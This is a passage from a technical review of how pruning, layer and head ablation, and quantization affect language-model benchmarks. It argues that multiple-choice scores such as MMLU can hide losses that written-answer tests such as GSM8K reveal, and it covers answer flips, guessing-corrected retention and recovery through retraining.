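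The pattern also appeared in two other models on TyDiQA, where the choice-only share was 39% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 50% for Phi-3-mini. On XQuAD, another multilingual set of questions about passages, the share for Qwen3-8B was 32%. Pruning with sample text from all the languages instead of only English raised accuracy in both formats, but the two accuracies were still about 44 points apart.

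Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the effect depended on size. Below 8 billion, multiple choice scores fell at least as much as open generation scores, so they didn't hide the damage. The researchers hypothesize that larger models store the relevant information more redundantly, so that enough survives pruning to identify an answer but not to rank it first. Phi-3-mini had a large gap despite its small size, which counts against any general rule about parameter counts.

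The larger limitation is that the model only reads a passage and writes a few words, with no intermediate results to keep track of. The experiment shows that a multiple choice score can fail to reflect worse written answers even when the task has no chain of steps, but it can't show how much of the collapse on GSM8K has the same cause.

### MMLU under three scoring procedures

Song and colleagues removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, one position at a time, and tested the models on MMLU, a standard exam, with three scoring methods. They compared the likelihoods of the answer options, scored the tokens of the continuation, and let the model generate text until it reached a final answer.

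Under both likelihood procedures, removing a layer hurt accuracy mainly when it was one of the earliest, and most later layers looked dispensable. When the models had to generate answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops, as it did on GSM8K. The likelihood and generation tests used questions from the same exam, so subject matter can't explain the difference. A developer who looked only at likelihood scores would conclude that much of the network was safe to delete.

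Song and colleagues infer that the deeper layers support multistep reasoning and consistency over long stretches of text, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. With a middle layer missing, the model could still identify most of the correct options, so it kept whatever knowledge that choice required. Its written answers could have failed because the reasoning broke down, because the model never stated a choice in the expected form, or because it didn't stop. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Song and colleagues also compare average scores, not individual questions, so their results don't provide a choice-only share to compare with the one for TyDiQA.

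### Flips behind a stable score

A question can also serve as its own control within a single format. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, by Dutta and colleagues, used this approach to count flips, the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model was compressed. Gains nearly matched losses, which seems surprising at first because a wrong answer on a four-option test has only one right option to move to, while a right answer has three wrong ones.

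They explain this by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. For Llama2-70B-chat on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. Rounding to 4 bits changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the one in three expected from random changes. Out of every 100 questions, 3.2 flipped from right to wrong and 2.4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.8 points. They saw the same pattern with pruning. As they removed more weights with Wanda, or more layers from the end of Llama2-13B, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first while flips rose steadily.

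They also tested the base version of Llama2-70B on GSM8K and on TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers to trivia questions:

| Test | 8-bit: change in accuracy | 8-bit: flips | 4-bit: change in accuracy | 4-bit: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.1 points | 1.7% | −0.8 points | 7.9% |
| TriviaQA | −0.2 points | 2.1% | −1.2 points | 4.3% |
| GSM8K | −0.3 points | 14.3% | −2.1 points | 18.5% |

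TriviaQA had about as few flips as MMLU at 8 bits and fewer at 4, so having to write the answer didn't by itself cause many flips. GSM8K may have had more because its answers are long, or because the model found it hard and got only 55% right before rounding. Dutta and colleagues favour difficulty as the explanation. Although 8-bit rounding caused many flips on GSM8K, it hardly changed overall accuracy. On the 1,319 test problems, the model lost about 96 correct answers and gained about 92.

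Some outcomes flip between right and wrong without any intervention, even with greedy decoding, because on a real server the rounding of intermediate results depends slightly on which other requests the chip is processing. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured these flips in Qwen3-4B on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks, all with written answers. Restarting the same model flipped 1.4% of the outcomes, and sending the questions in a different order flipped 1.7%. Storing the weights in 8 bits flipped 3.4%. Rane then switched to a mode that removes the dependence on other requests. In that mode, restarts changed nothing but 8-bit weights still flipped 3.4%, so those flips come from rounding the weights.

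Long solutions were the least stable. On MATH-500, changing server settings that should not affect the answers flipped 4.5% to 6.5% of them. Noise of this kind may therefore account for part of the 14% flip rate that Dutta and colleagues found on GSM8K, although their model and software were different.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, made a similar check on two models that choose from a fixed set of options. Restarting, changing software and changing how many requests ran together altered at most 0.9% of 2,400 choices. Rounding to 4 bits altered between 3.5% and 5.8%. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the bigger model gave six fewer correct answers than the original. It got 436 questions wrong that the original got right, and 430 right that the original got wrong.

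*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in published results, using 1,707 comparisons between an original and a quantized model on the same task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, more than five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Most of the data come from volunteers' quantizations of models from 2023. Newer quantizations from a commercial vendor had a median flip rate of 4.8%, but accuracy also changed less, so the ratio was still about five. Singh had no repeat runs of the unaltered models, so the flip rates include any flips that would have happened without quantization. Many of the comparisons also rest on small sets of questions.

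Flips are also common when a language model judges other models' answers. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of the decisions that Qwen2.5-7B made as a judge. Of these changes, 96 corrected a mistake and 94 introduced one, so accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) is weaker support than its headline figure makes it appear. It measured the share of questions that both the original model and its rounded copy got right, found a maximum of 68.2%, and described the remaining 31.8% as flips, but that remainder includes questions that both got wrong. With the accuracies reported for this case, 80.8% before rounding and 71.0% after, the flip rate works out at 15.4%. Even this may be too high, because the originals may have run under a different set-up from the rounded copies. In these tests, rounding to 8 bits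 lowered the same model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, by ten points, whereas Dutta and colleagues mostly saw changes of about a point on ARC at that precision.

It is less certain whether flips on a multiple choice test predict worse writing. Dutta and colleagues tested their models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama2-70B-chat's score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits, and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made errors that the original avoided. However, Llama2-13B-chat's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 at 4 bits, which they attributed to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain much of the larger model's decline.

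### What paired designs can and cannot show

When the same model loses more accuracy on the same questions in open generation than in multiple choice, the difference must come from how the questions are asked or scored. A paired design also shows whether the model previously answered each question correctly, so researchers can separate new failures from old ones.

Researchers need to compare the two formats before the intervention as well as after it, because unaltered models also show format gaps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that five unaltered models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU questions in multiple choice than in open form. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about recordings, 19% of the paired results were right only in multiple choice and 6% only in open form. On one item, all five models tested gave the correct answer in their own words,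 but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option from the list. A researcher who tested only an altered model might blame the intervention for gaps like these.

Changing the format usually changes the grading too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used fixed rules to grade multiple choice answers and a second model to judge open answers, and warns that its results mix the effects of format and grading. When Singh rescored the same GSM8K outputs from one model, changing only the rule for extracting the final number, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Comparing scores before and after an intervention cancels a constant grading bias, but not one that grows when the altered model phrases its answers differently.

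Multistep reasoning is hard to study this way, because likelihood scoring doesn't let the model write out intermediate steps. The model that Cobbe and colleagues trained solved few arithmetic problems without them. In a paired test on such problems, the original model would answer few questions correctly in both formats, and many of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. A fairer test for arithmetic would let the model write out its working in both conditions and change only whether the prompt includes the options.

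## Experiments that remove single layers and attention heads

Changing a question's format can reveal damage, but it can't show which part of the model an answer depended on. To find that part, researchers remove one layer or attention head, rerun a benchmark, and restore the component before removing the next. They then plot the lost accuracy against each component's depth in the model. If the plots for two benchmarks differ, deleting layers that barely affect one score may greatly lower the other.

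Removing a layer is simple because each block adds its output to the vector that it receives:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Without the second term, the next block receives $h_{\ell-1}$ unchanged. The output of an attention layer is also a sum, with one term per head, so researchers can delete a single head in the same way.

### Maps for different benchmarks

When Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on HellaSwag fell by up to 30 points for the earliest layers and hardly changed for the others. The pattern was similar for key-value retrieval, which means finding the value that belongs to a given key. Accuracy fell by up to 80 points when they removed one of the first few layers, but stayed nearly perfect when they removed a later one. Qwen3-8B showed a different pattern on GSM8K, with sharp drops at layers 6, 23 and 35 that exceeded 50 points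 in the worst cases. Its 36 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 35 is the last.

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval sit in shallow layers and that reasoning relies on deeper ones. But they scored HellaSwag and retrieval by likelihood and GSM8K by written answers, and their own MMLU experiment had shown that middle and deep layers start to matter once a model has to write its answer. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of answer format from the effect of subject. Llama-3.1-8B also fits the conclusion poorly, because its largest GSM8K losses, of 60 points or more, came at shallow and middle layers.

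They ran one mathematics test under likelihood scoring, the multiple choice benchmark MathQA. Removing middle layers also lowered the score, as it should if arithmetic depends on those layers in any format, but the largest loss was only about 6 points. Either multiple choice mathematics tests detect this damage poorly, or the original model scored too close to chance to lose much more.

### Comparing tasks that all need written answers

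*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) measures how removing single layers affects models' performance on mathematics and trivia questions. Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama-3.1-8B, cut accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the most damaging single removal cut accuracy by 10–30%. The models wrote their answers to both kinds of question, so the need to write can't explain the difference. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions trained further by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation (training on another model's outputs).

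The critical layers probably do something that arithmetic needs more than recall does. Compounding errors could also produce a gap between the two. If a removal made every step fail a fifth of the time, a one-step recall question would lose 20% of its accuracy and a five-step problem 67%, which is close to what Nepal and colleagues found. But then TriviaQA should dip at the same layers as mathematics, only less deeply, and they describe its losses as small and fairly even across depth. They first wrote that factual recall has no critical layers. In a later abstract of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, they claim only that its drops are relatively smaller, which is the safer reading.

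Shrestha and colleagues, from the same research group, extended the comparison to code and summaries by removing single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Removing particular layers sharply lowered GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores, and these layers differed between models and tasks. XSUM summaries stayed mostly stable, except where a removal made the text incoherent. Removing a layer therefore does not, in general, destroy a model's ability to write a sentence or two. The scores may also understate the damage to summaries, because a slightly worse summary can still earn most of the credit, whereas one wrong number fails a mathematics problem.

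Shrestha and colleagues tested whether such losses occur because pruned models get stuck repeating themselves, a common explanation. They counted repeated four-token sequences and measured how alike the outputs were. Repetition rose along with failures at some layers, such as layer 2 in Qwen, but the text stayed largely normal near the sharpest GSM8K and HumanEval+ drops in Qwen and Llama. At layer 24 in Mistral, repetition jumped while scores held up, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept generating text.

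The wrong solutions were often fluent. Nepal and colleagues asked Qwen how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. With layer 23 removed, Qwen correctly calculated her speed as 0.4 pages per minute and set up 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. It then converted 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40.

### Arithmetic scored on the first token

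Examples like Joy's suggest that the model has become worse at calculating, but a long solution gives it many other ways to fail. Shrestha and colleagues excluded these with their first-token test, which uses 200 problems from a public arithmetic set, each combining three single-digit numbers. They restricted the output to the digits 0 to 9 and read the model's probabilities for the next token. For each pruned model, they recorded how often the correct digit ranked first and how much its log-probability had changed from the original model's.

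Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures. The model didn't have to maintain a chain of thought, find a stopping point or follow an answer format, so failures at these tasks can't explain the loss. GSM8K scores also dropped when roughly the same layers were removed. Shrestha and colleagues infer that a significant share of the GSM8K errors comes directly from impaired arithmetic. The overlap in layers makes this plausible but doesn't show how large the share is. Giving the pruned model a calculator would test this more directly, because its GSM8K score should recover to the extent that calculation was the problem.

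This test is close to multiple choice scoring because the model ranks ten candidates and writes nothing. The damage is still clear, so part of the gap between MMLU and GSM8K comes from MMLU's subject matter.

However, the test still requires more than one step. To answer (7 + 5) − 6, the model has to compute 12 internally and use it within the same pass, whereas in a written solution it could write down 12 first. Even the original Llama got only about 60% of the problems right. The test may therefore exaggerate the damage to simple written steps. But Shrestha and colleagues also show a pruned model failing at such steps. Working out how many eggs 32 chickens lay at six a day, it wrote 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548.

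### Brackets in code

A syntax error in code is equivalent to a miscalculation. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, the pruned model had to write a program that finds the smallest number of changes needed to make a list read the same in both directions. The model wrote a correct algorithm but closed a square bracket with a round one, `arr[n - 1 - i)`. That one character prevents Python from running the program, so every unit test fails.

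The researchers used the error messages from programs that failed to run to sort the failures into unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a sharp rise in unbalanced parentheses. Nepal and colleagues had identified the same layer in the same model family as critical for mathematics, so removing it affects more than mathematics. The layer may support a more general operation that both arithmetic and bracket matching need, or its removal may disturb the layers after it.

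Some of Mistral's coding failures were less serious. Certain removals made it garble the marks that separate code from ordinary text, which can prevent the grader from finding the program. In those cases, a score of zero is weak evidence that the model could no longer program.

### Single attention heads

Song and colleagues then removed the 32 heads of layer 35 in Qwen3-8B one at a time. Most removals lowered GSM8K accuracy little or not at all, but a few lowered it by about 60 points each. Heads that share the same keys and values showed similar losses, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The large losses can't be each head's share of the model's reasoning ability, because any two of them add up to more than 100 points. Layer 35 is also the last layer, so its output goes almost directly into the logits for every token. Removing a head there could damage word choice in any long text, and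 GSM8K accuracy alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model lost reasoning ability.

In a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the most important single head in layers 12, 18 and 30 lowers accuracy by only about 3, 1.5 and 0.8 points. Song and colleagues still describe reasoning in this model as relying on a few specialised heads, but the two smaller drops could be noise. If removing a head flipped 10% of the outcomes on the 1,319 test problems at random, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 0.9 points. Among 32 heads whose removal has no real effect, the largest measured drop would then typically be about 1.8 points.

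A distilled model can still depend heavily on a single attention head. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed one head from each of two distilled Qwen models. GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model. As a comparison, Mishra removed three randomly chosen heads from early layers of each model. These removals barely affected accuracy in the smaller model. In the larger one, removing either of two heads changed accuracy by less than 2 points, but removing the third lowered it by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from this comparison and calls for testing 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and checking that the model still produces readable answers.

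*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that removing a selected set of heads lowered chain-of-thought accuracy from 65.6% to zero, but that removing a random set as a control lowered it to 37.5%. Part of the drop therefore can't be attributed to which heads were removed. The selected heads also contributed when the model answered directly, so they weren't specific to written reasoning.

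### From a broken task to a location

A large drop shows that the model as it stands can't do the task without the component, but not that the component does the task. When Nepal and colleagues removed the MLP from layer 1 of Qwen or layer 2 of Llama, the models failed completely because later layers need what these early ones produce, not because all the models' abilities are stored there. Every removal has some of this effect, since later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls the resulting loss "downstream breakage".

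A component can be important even if removing it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its contribution and partly compensated for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether this is a repair. They adjusted important neurons gradually instead of deleting them, while models judged statements true or false. Many later neurons opposed the signal even in the intact model, and their opposition shrank in proportion as the signal weakened. Under either explanation, the measured drop understates the removed component's contribution.

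When several layers can do the same job, removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Removing any single MLP layer had an effect of no more than about 0.03 on factual recall, but restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78. The similar losses across layers on TriviaQA may likewise mean that several layers can each supply a fact, and not that recall has no particular location.

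The results also depend on the method of removal. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cut off everything above a chosen layer of a 32-layer model that mixes two kinds of attention. Retrieval stayed at chance until the cutoff reached layer 19, whereas Song and colleagues had found that it depended mostly on the first few layers. The models have different architectures, but the methods also test different things. Cutting off the upper layers tests whether the model can already answer at that depth, while skipping one layer tests whether the model can answer without it. The method matters for heads too. A pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) replaced heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros. Removing five "reasoning heads" this way lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five ordinary heads.

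Newer studies differ on which parts of a model matter most for reasoning. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) places most reasoning in the late layers of models that also process images, while *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the most important heads in the middle. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested models under a billion parameters that combine attention with a mechanism that needs less computation, and found the greatest sensitivity in early and middle components. Removing every attention path from Falcon-H1-0.5B cut its GSM8K score from 40% to zero on a sample of 100 problems. Damage on this scale also showed on MMLU, where the score fell from 56.8% to 22.8%, about the level of random guessing.

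To test directly whether reasoning has its own components, Mishra also ranked groups of neurons by their total effect on the model's chain of thought, and separately by how much that effect exceeded their effect on comparable text without reasoning. Removing the top 1% by total effect raised the loss on reasoning text by 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the top 1% by reasoning-specific effect. The neurons that mattered most for reasoning were largely those that also mattered for text without reasoning.

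### From one layer to many

Developers who prune a model remove many layers at once, and they can't predict the total effect by adding up the effects of single removals. Each removal changes the input to all later layers, as *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) points out, so it also changes what those layers contribute. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), Su, Xiang and colleagues measured how far such sums are from the true effect by building about 53,000 pruned versions of four models. They removed layers in pairs and recorded the increase in prediction loss on Wikipedia text. In Qwen3-1.7B, the increase from removing two pairs together differed by an average of 21% from the sum of the increases from removing each pair alone. With six pairs, the average difference was 50%.

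Outside a few critical layers, removing two nearby pairs did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each pair alone. The layers that look most expendable individually tend to be neighbours, so deleting them together is a poor choice. Choosing four pairs this way gave Gemma-3-4B a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 581% above that of the best possible selection. Among the critical layers, the sum overestimated the damage, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. Losses on GSM8K may combine differently from losses on Wikipedia text, but nothing suggests that adding them up would give a more accurate estimate.

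Single-layer maps still help researchers choose what to test. *SliMOO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found one MLP layer that mattered for every task and another that mattered mainly for code. The researchers used such maps to guide a search over combinations, then measured each combination as a whole. Shrestha and colleagues likewise retested three models on their arithmetic problems after removing a quarter of each model's layers. First-token accuracy averaged 29%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits, and recovery training reversed only part of the loss.

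## Benchmark comparisons of pruned models

A language model can lose a large share of its layers and still do well on MMLU. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the run of consecutive layers whose output differed least from its input, then briefly retrained the remaining model on web text. These runs were mostly in the deeper part of the models. Llama-2-70B kept nearly its full MMLU score until 40% to 50% of its 80 layers were gone, then fell to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

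Well before that point, even after retraining, the models' error in predicting the next token of web text rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed more blocks. They considered two explanations for why MMLU scores did not reflect this. The deeper layers might matter little for stored knowledge but a lot for complicated computation, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers.

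To decide between these explanations, the researchers ran pruned versions of Llama-2-70B on three more tests. GSM8K scores fell as soon as any blocks were removed, which either explanation predicts. HellaSwag scores also fell immediately, although HellaSwag is a multiple choice test. MMLU scores held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning before choosing an option. If the answer format alone hid the damage, HellaSwag scores should have held steady and MMLU scores with written reasoning should have fallen.

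The original model scored about 69% on MMLU when it answered directly and only about 43% when it reasoned first. Writing out its reasoning evidently didn't help it, so the plateau on written MMLU doesn't show that a useful chain of thought survived pruning. Song and colleagues also saw the opposite in two smaller models, whose generated MMLU answers got worse when middle or deep layers were missing. Llama-2-70B has more than twice as many layers as either model and may be able to lose more layers without harm.

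### Why studies disagree about HellaSwag

Later studies found smaller drops on HellaSwag. When He and colleagues set half the weights in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to zero, its HellaSwag score declined only mildly, while its GSM8K score dropped sharply under the more regular sparsity patterns.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Gromov and colleagues describe the shape of a curve, and a score that starts to fall when the first block is removed can still be high several blocks later. The rest seems to depend on what the developer removes. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared several compressed versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B. With half the weights zeroed by Wanda, chance-corrected retention works out at 80% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU. With half the layers removed and long retraining afterward, it was 82% on HellaSwag and 99% on MMLU. Shrestha and colleagues removed about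 a quarter of the layers from four models and retrained them. Their Llama and Gemma models usually lost more on HellaSwag than on MMLU, but Qwen lost less on HellaSwag when the layers were selected using Block Influence.

Differences in scoring may explain why HellaSwag scores tend to fall earlier than MMLU scores. HellaSwag evaluations normally use the cloze format, so they depend on the next-token predictions that got worse with each block removed, whereas MMLU evaluations normally compare only the option letters. If so, an early fall on HellaSwag does not show that the model reasons worse. None of these studies tested this explanation by scoring both benchmarks in both formats.

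### Mistral with eight layers missing

The Mistral model that kept 95% of its MMLU score and lost all of its GSM8K score comes from a wider comparison. He and colleagues removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers and ran ten benchmarks, including these seven:

| Benchmark | Answer format | Original | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | choice | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
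| OpenBookQA (science) | choice | 47.0 | 46.8 | 41.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | choice | 85.9 | 86.0 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K | written | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | written | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | written | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | written | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

Scores on the multiple choice tests fell when the MLP layers were removed. After correction for guessing, the pruned model retained 92% of its original score on MMLU, 79% on BoolQ and 74% on OpenBookQA. It scored zero on GSM8K, which a developer would have had no reason to expect from those figures.

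The NQ-Open row is the most informative because its questions require only short facts, without arithmetic or multiple steps. Without the MLP layers, the model kept only 7% of its NQ-Open score. It had largely lost the ability to write any answer, so we can't tell from its GSM8K score whether it could still calculate.

Removing attention layers did less harm, and the model kept 75% of its score on both GSM8K and NQ-Open. If the removal had damaged multistep reasoning in particular, the GSM8K score should have fallen further than the NQ-Open score. The MBPP score did fall almost to zero, perhaps because one wrong character can break a program. The HumanEval score fell from 4.9 to zero, but that is a loss of only about eight solved tasks.

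The effects of pruning also vary among tests that require no writing. He et al. made the same cuts in E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral that finds relevant documents by comparing vectors. Removing the attention layers lowered its average score from 58.9 to 53.4. Removing the MLP layers, which had ruined writing, did less damage to retrieval, lowering the score to 56.8.

### Retention corrected for guessing

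Von Rad and colleagues describe a "knowledge bias" in compression. For LLaMA-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity, they report average retention of 84% on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. These averages don't subtract the score expected from guessing, which makes retention look higher on multiple choice tests.

Besides Wanda and SparseGPT, their study covers smaller models made from the original by distillation. Minitron-Depth has half of LLaMA's layers, Minitron-Width keeps the layers but makes them narrower, and Low-Rank Clone is a compressed version of Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives retention on three benchmarks, with MMLU before and after the correction:

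| Model and method | MMLU | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Wanda 50% | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| LLaMA, SparseGPT 50% | 79% | 64% | 48% | 28% |
| LLaMA, Wanda 2:4 | 45% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| LLaMA, SparseGPT 2:4 | 46% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| LLaMA, Minitron-Depth | 99% | 99% | 39% | 19% |
| LLaMA, Minitron-Width | 94% | 91% | 67% | 41% |
| Qwen, Wanda 50% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 56% |
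| Qwen, SparseGPT 50% | 93% | 89% | 86% | 57% |
| Qwen, Wanda 2:4 | 76% | 63% | 45% | 12% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT 2:4 | 77% | 65% | 48% | 9% |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 90% | 85% | 74% | 21% |

For LLaMA at 2:4 sparsity, correcting for guessing removes the gap between MMLU and GSM8K entirely. The pruned model's MMLU score of 27.6 was close to the 25 expected from guessing, so the collapse was visible in the raw score but hidden by the uncorrected retention of 45%. With unstructured Wanda pruning, the correction shrinks the gap from 41 points to 17.

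Qwen at 50% sparsity shows little gap on GSM8K (90% against 87%), but it kept only 56% on MATH-500. A developer who used GSM8K as the only written test would have missed most of that loss. MATH-500 solutions tend to be longer, so compounding errors could explain the difference, but the individual steps are also harder.

In models with layers removed, the gap between MMLU and GSM8K remains large after correction. Minitron-Depth kept 99% on MMLU and 39% on GSM8K with or without correction, and Mistral without its MLP layers still kept 92% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K after correction. By contrast, none of the eight weight-pruned models in the table has a corrected gap above 18 points. Minitron-Width, which had similar training to Minitron-Depth, did much better on GSM8K. Von Rad and colleagues ran a further layer-removal test and concluded that losing depth matters more than which layers are removed.

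Some of Minitron's loss may come from missing training. Shrestha and colleagues point out that the public Minitron-Depth model predates its developers' later training in mathematics, code and instruction following, whereas the LLaMA model in this comparison was instruction-tuned. But missing training can't explain all of the loss. On their first-token arithmetic test, the LLaMA base model, which also lacks that training, got 58% right, while Minitron-Depth got 13%, barely above guessing. Further fine-tuning did not restore the ability.

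Another multiple choice test did expose damage to Minitron-Depth. On Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU that also has four options per question, Minitron-Depth scored 42.8 against LLaMA's 56.0. Its corrected retention was 57%, compared with 99% on the English exam. Multiple choice tests can therefore reveal a loss if their questions cover the damaged ability.

The sample text used to choose which weights to delete also affects the gap. SparseGPT normally uses general web text. Von Rad and colleagues replaced that text with problems from two mathematics sets and a science exam. The pruned LLaMA's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55, while its knowledge scores held up. They suspect that developers have tuned pruning methods to the tests they usually report, such as MMLU. However, the new sample came partly from GSM8K itself, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of reasoning.

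### A reasoning test with little to lose

The 40% reasoning average covers three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Performance on GPQA-Diamond appears robust to pruning, since the four weight-pruned versions of LLaMA kept between 67% and 74% of the original model's score. Von Rad and colleagues attribute this to the multiple choice format.

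The original LLaMA scored only 33.3, about eight points above guessing, and the pruned versions scored between 22.2 and 24.6, slightly below guessing. The pruned models show no sign of whatever ability the original had on these questions. Their retention seems high only because it is a chance-level score divided by a slightly better one. With so few questions, each score has a sampling error of about three points.

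GPQA-Diamond also raises the reasoning averages. Under Wanda at 50%, the reported 40% is the mean of 25%, 25% and GPQA-Diamond's 70%. Under Wanda at 2:4, LLaMA retained only 6% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH-500, but its average reasoning retention is 31% because GPQA-Diamond contributes four fifths of it. The guessing floor can therefore make reasoning, as well as knowledge, look better preserved than it is.

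### Instruction models and reasoning models

Models trained to write long chains of thought might be more fragile to pruning. In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pruned two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on long worked solutions. They used each model's own training data both to guide the pruning and to retrain the model afterwards, because other data had given near-zero scores on the harder tasks.

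The table averages their results for four ways of removing layers. The classification column covers seven multiple choice tests, and the correction uses each test's number of options. The column for short written tasks covers instruction following, factual questions and code.

| Share removed | Classification | Classification, corrected | Short written tasks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 72% |
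| 40% | 75% | 52% | 36% | 4% |
| 60% | 59% | 21% | 12% | 0% |

With 20% of layers removed, correcting for guesses closes most of the gap between choosing answers and writing them out. With 40% removed, the reasoning model solved almost no MATH-500 problems, while the instruction model kept half of its multiple choice ability. Performance on some harder tests collapsed after less pruning. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the reasoning model went from solving six out of 30 to solving one or none after losing 20% of its layers.

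The table leaves out TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which Ding and colleagues counted among their written tasks but scored as multiple choice. After one method removed 60% of the model's layers, its TruthfulQA score was 47.1, compared with 46.8 originally, while its HumanEval score fell from 84.2 to zero. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor measure of the damage caused by pruning.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the MATH-500 scores come from a different model, a reasoning model, so they reflect its much longer answers as well as the task. Nobody ran the pruned instruction model on the same problems. The retraining may also have caused the failures. With SkipGPT, a method that decides for each token which layers to skip, the instruction model kept 97% of its classification score and nearly all of its HumanEval score while skipping 60% of the computation. The reasoning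 model scored zero on MATH-500 when skipping only 20%. Its training loss had stayed high, so the zero may be due more to failed training than to reasoning being especially sensitive to skipped computation.

### Retraining after pruning

A low score right after pruning could mean that the remaining layers only need to readjust. Shrestha and colleagues removed eight of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which cut its GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9%. They had the original model write eight solutions to every problem in GSM8K's training set, then retrained all of the pruned model's weights on about 54,000 of those solutions. The score rose to 51.5% at best. Qwen recovered from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

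The same study got a better result than 51.5%, even though the training data behind that score closely matched the test. The pruned Llama reached 60.1% when the researchers trained a small set of added weights on the original model's answers to a broad mix of prompts. A Mistral model with seven layers removed reached 18.2% with the same method and 28.5% after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, although its score fell sharply when the reinforcement learning went on too long. These figures show what particular training methods recover on a modest budget, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible. Still, the Llama that regained 76% of its GSM8K score regained 98% of its MMLU score.

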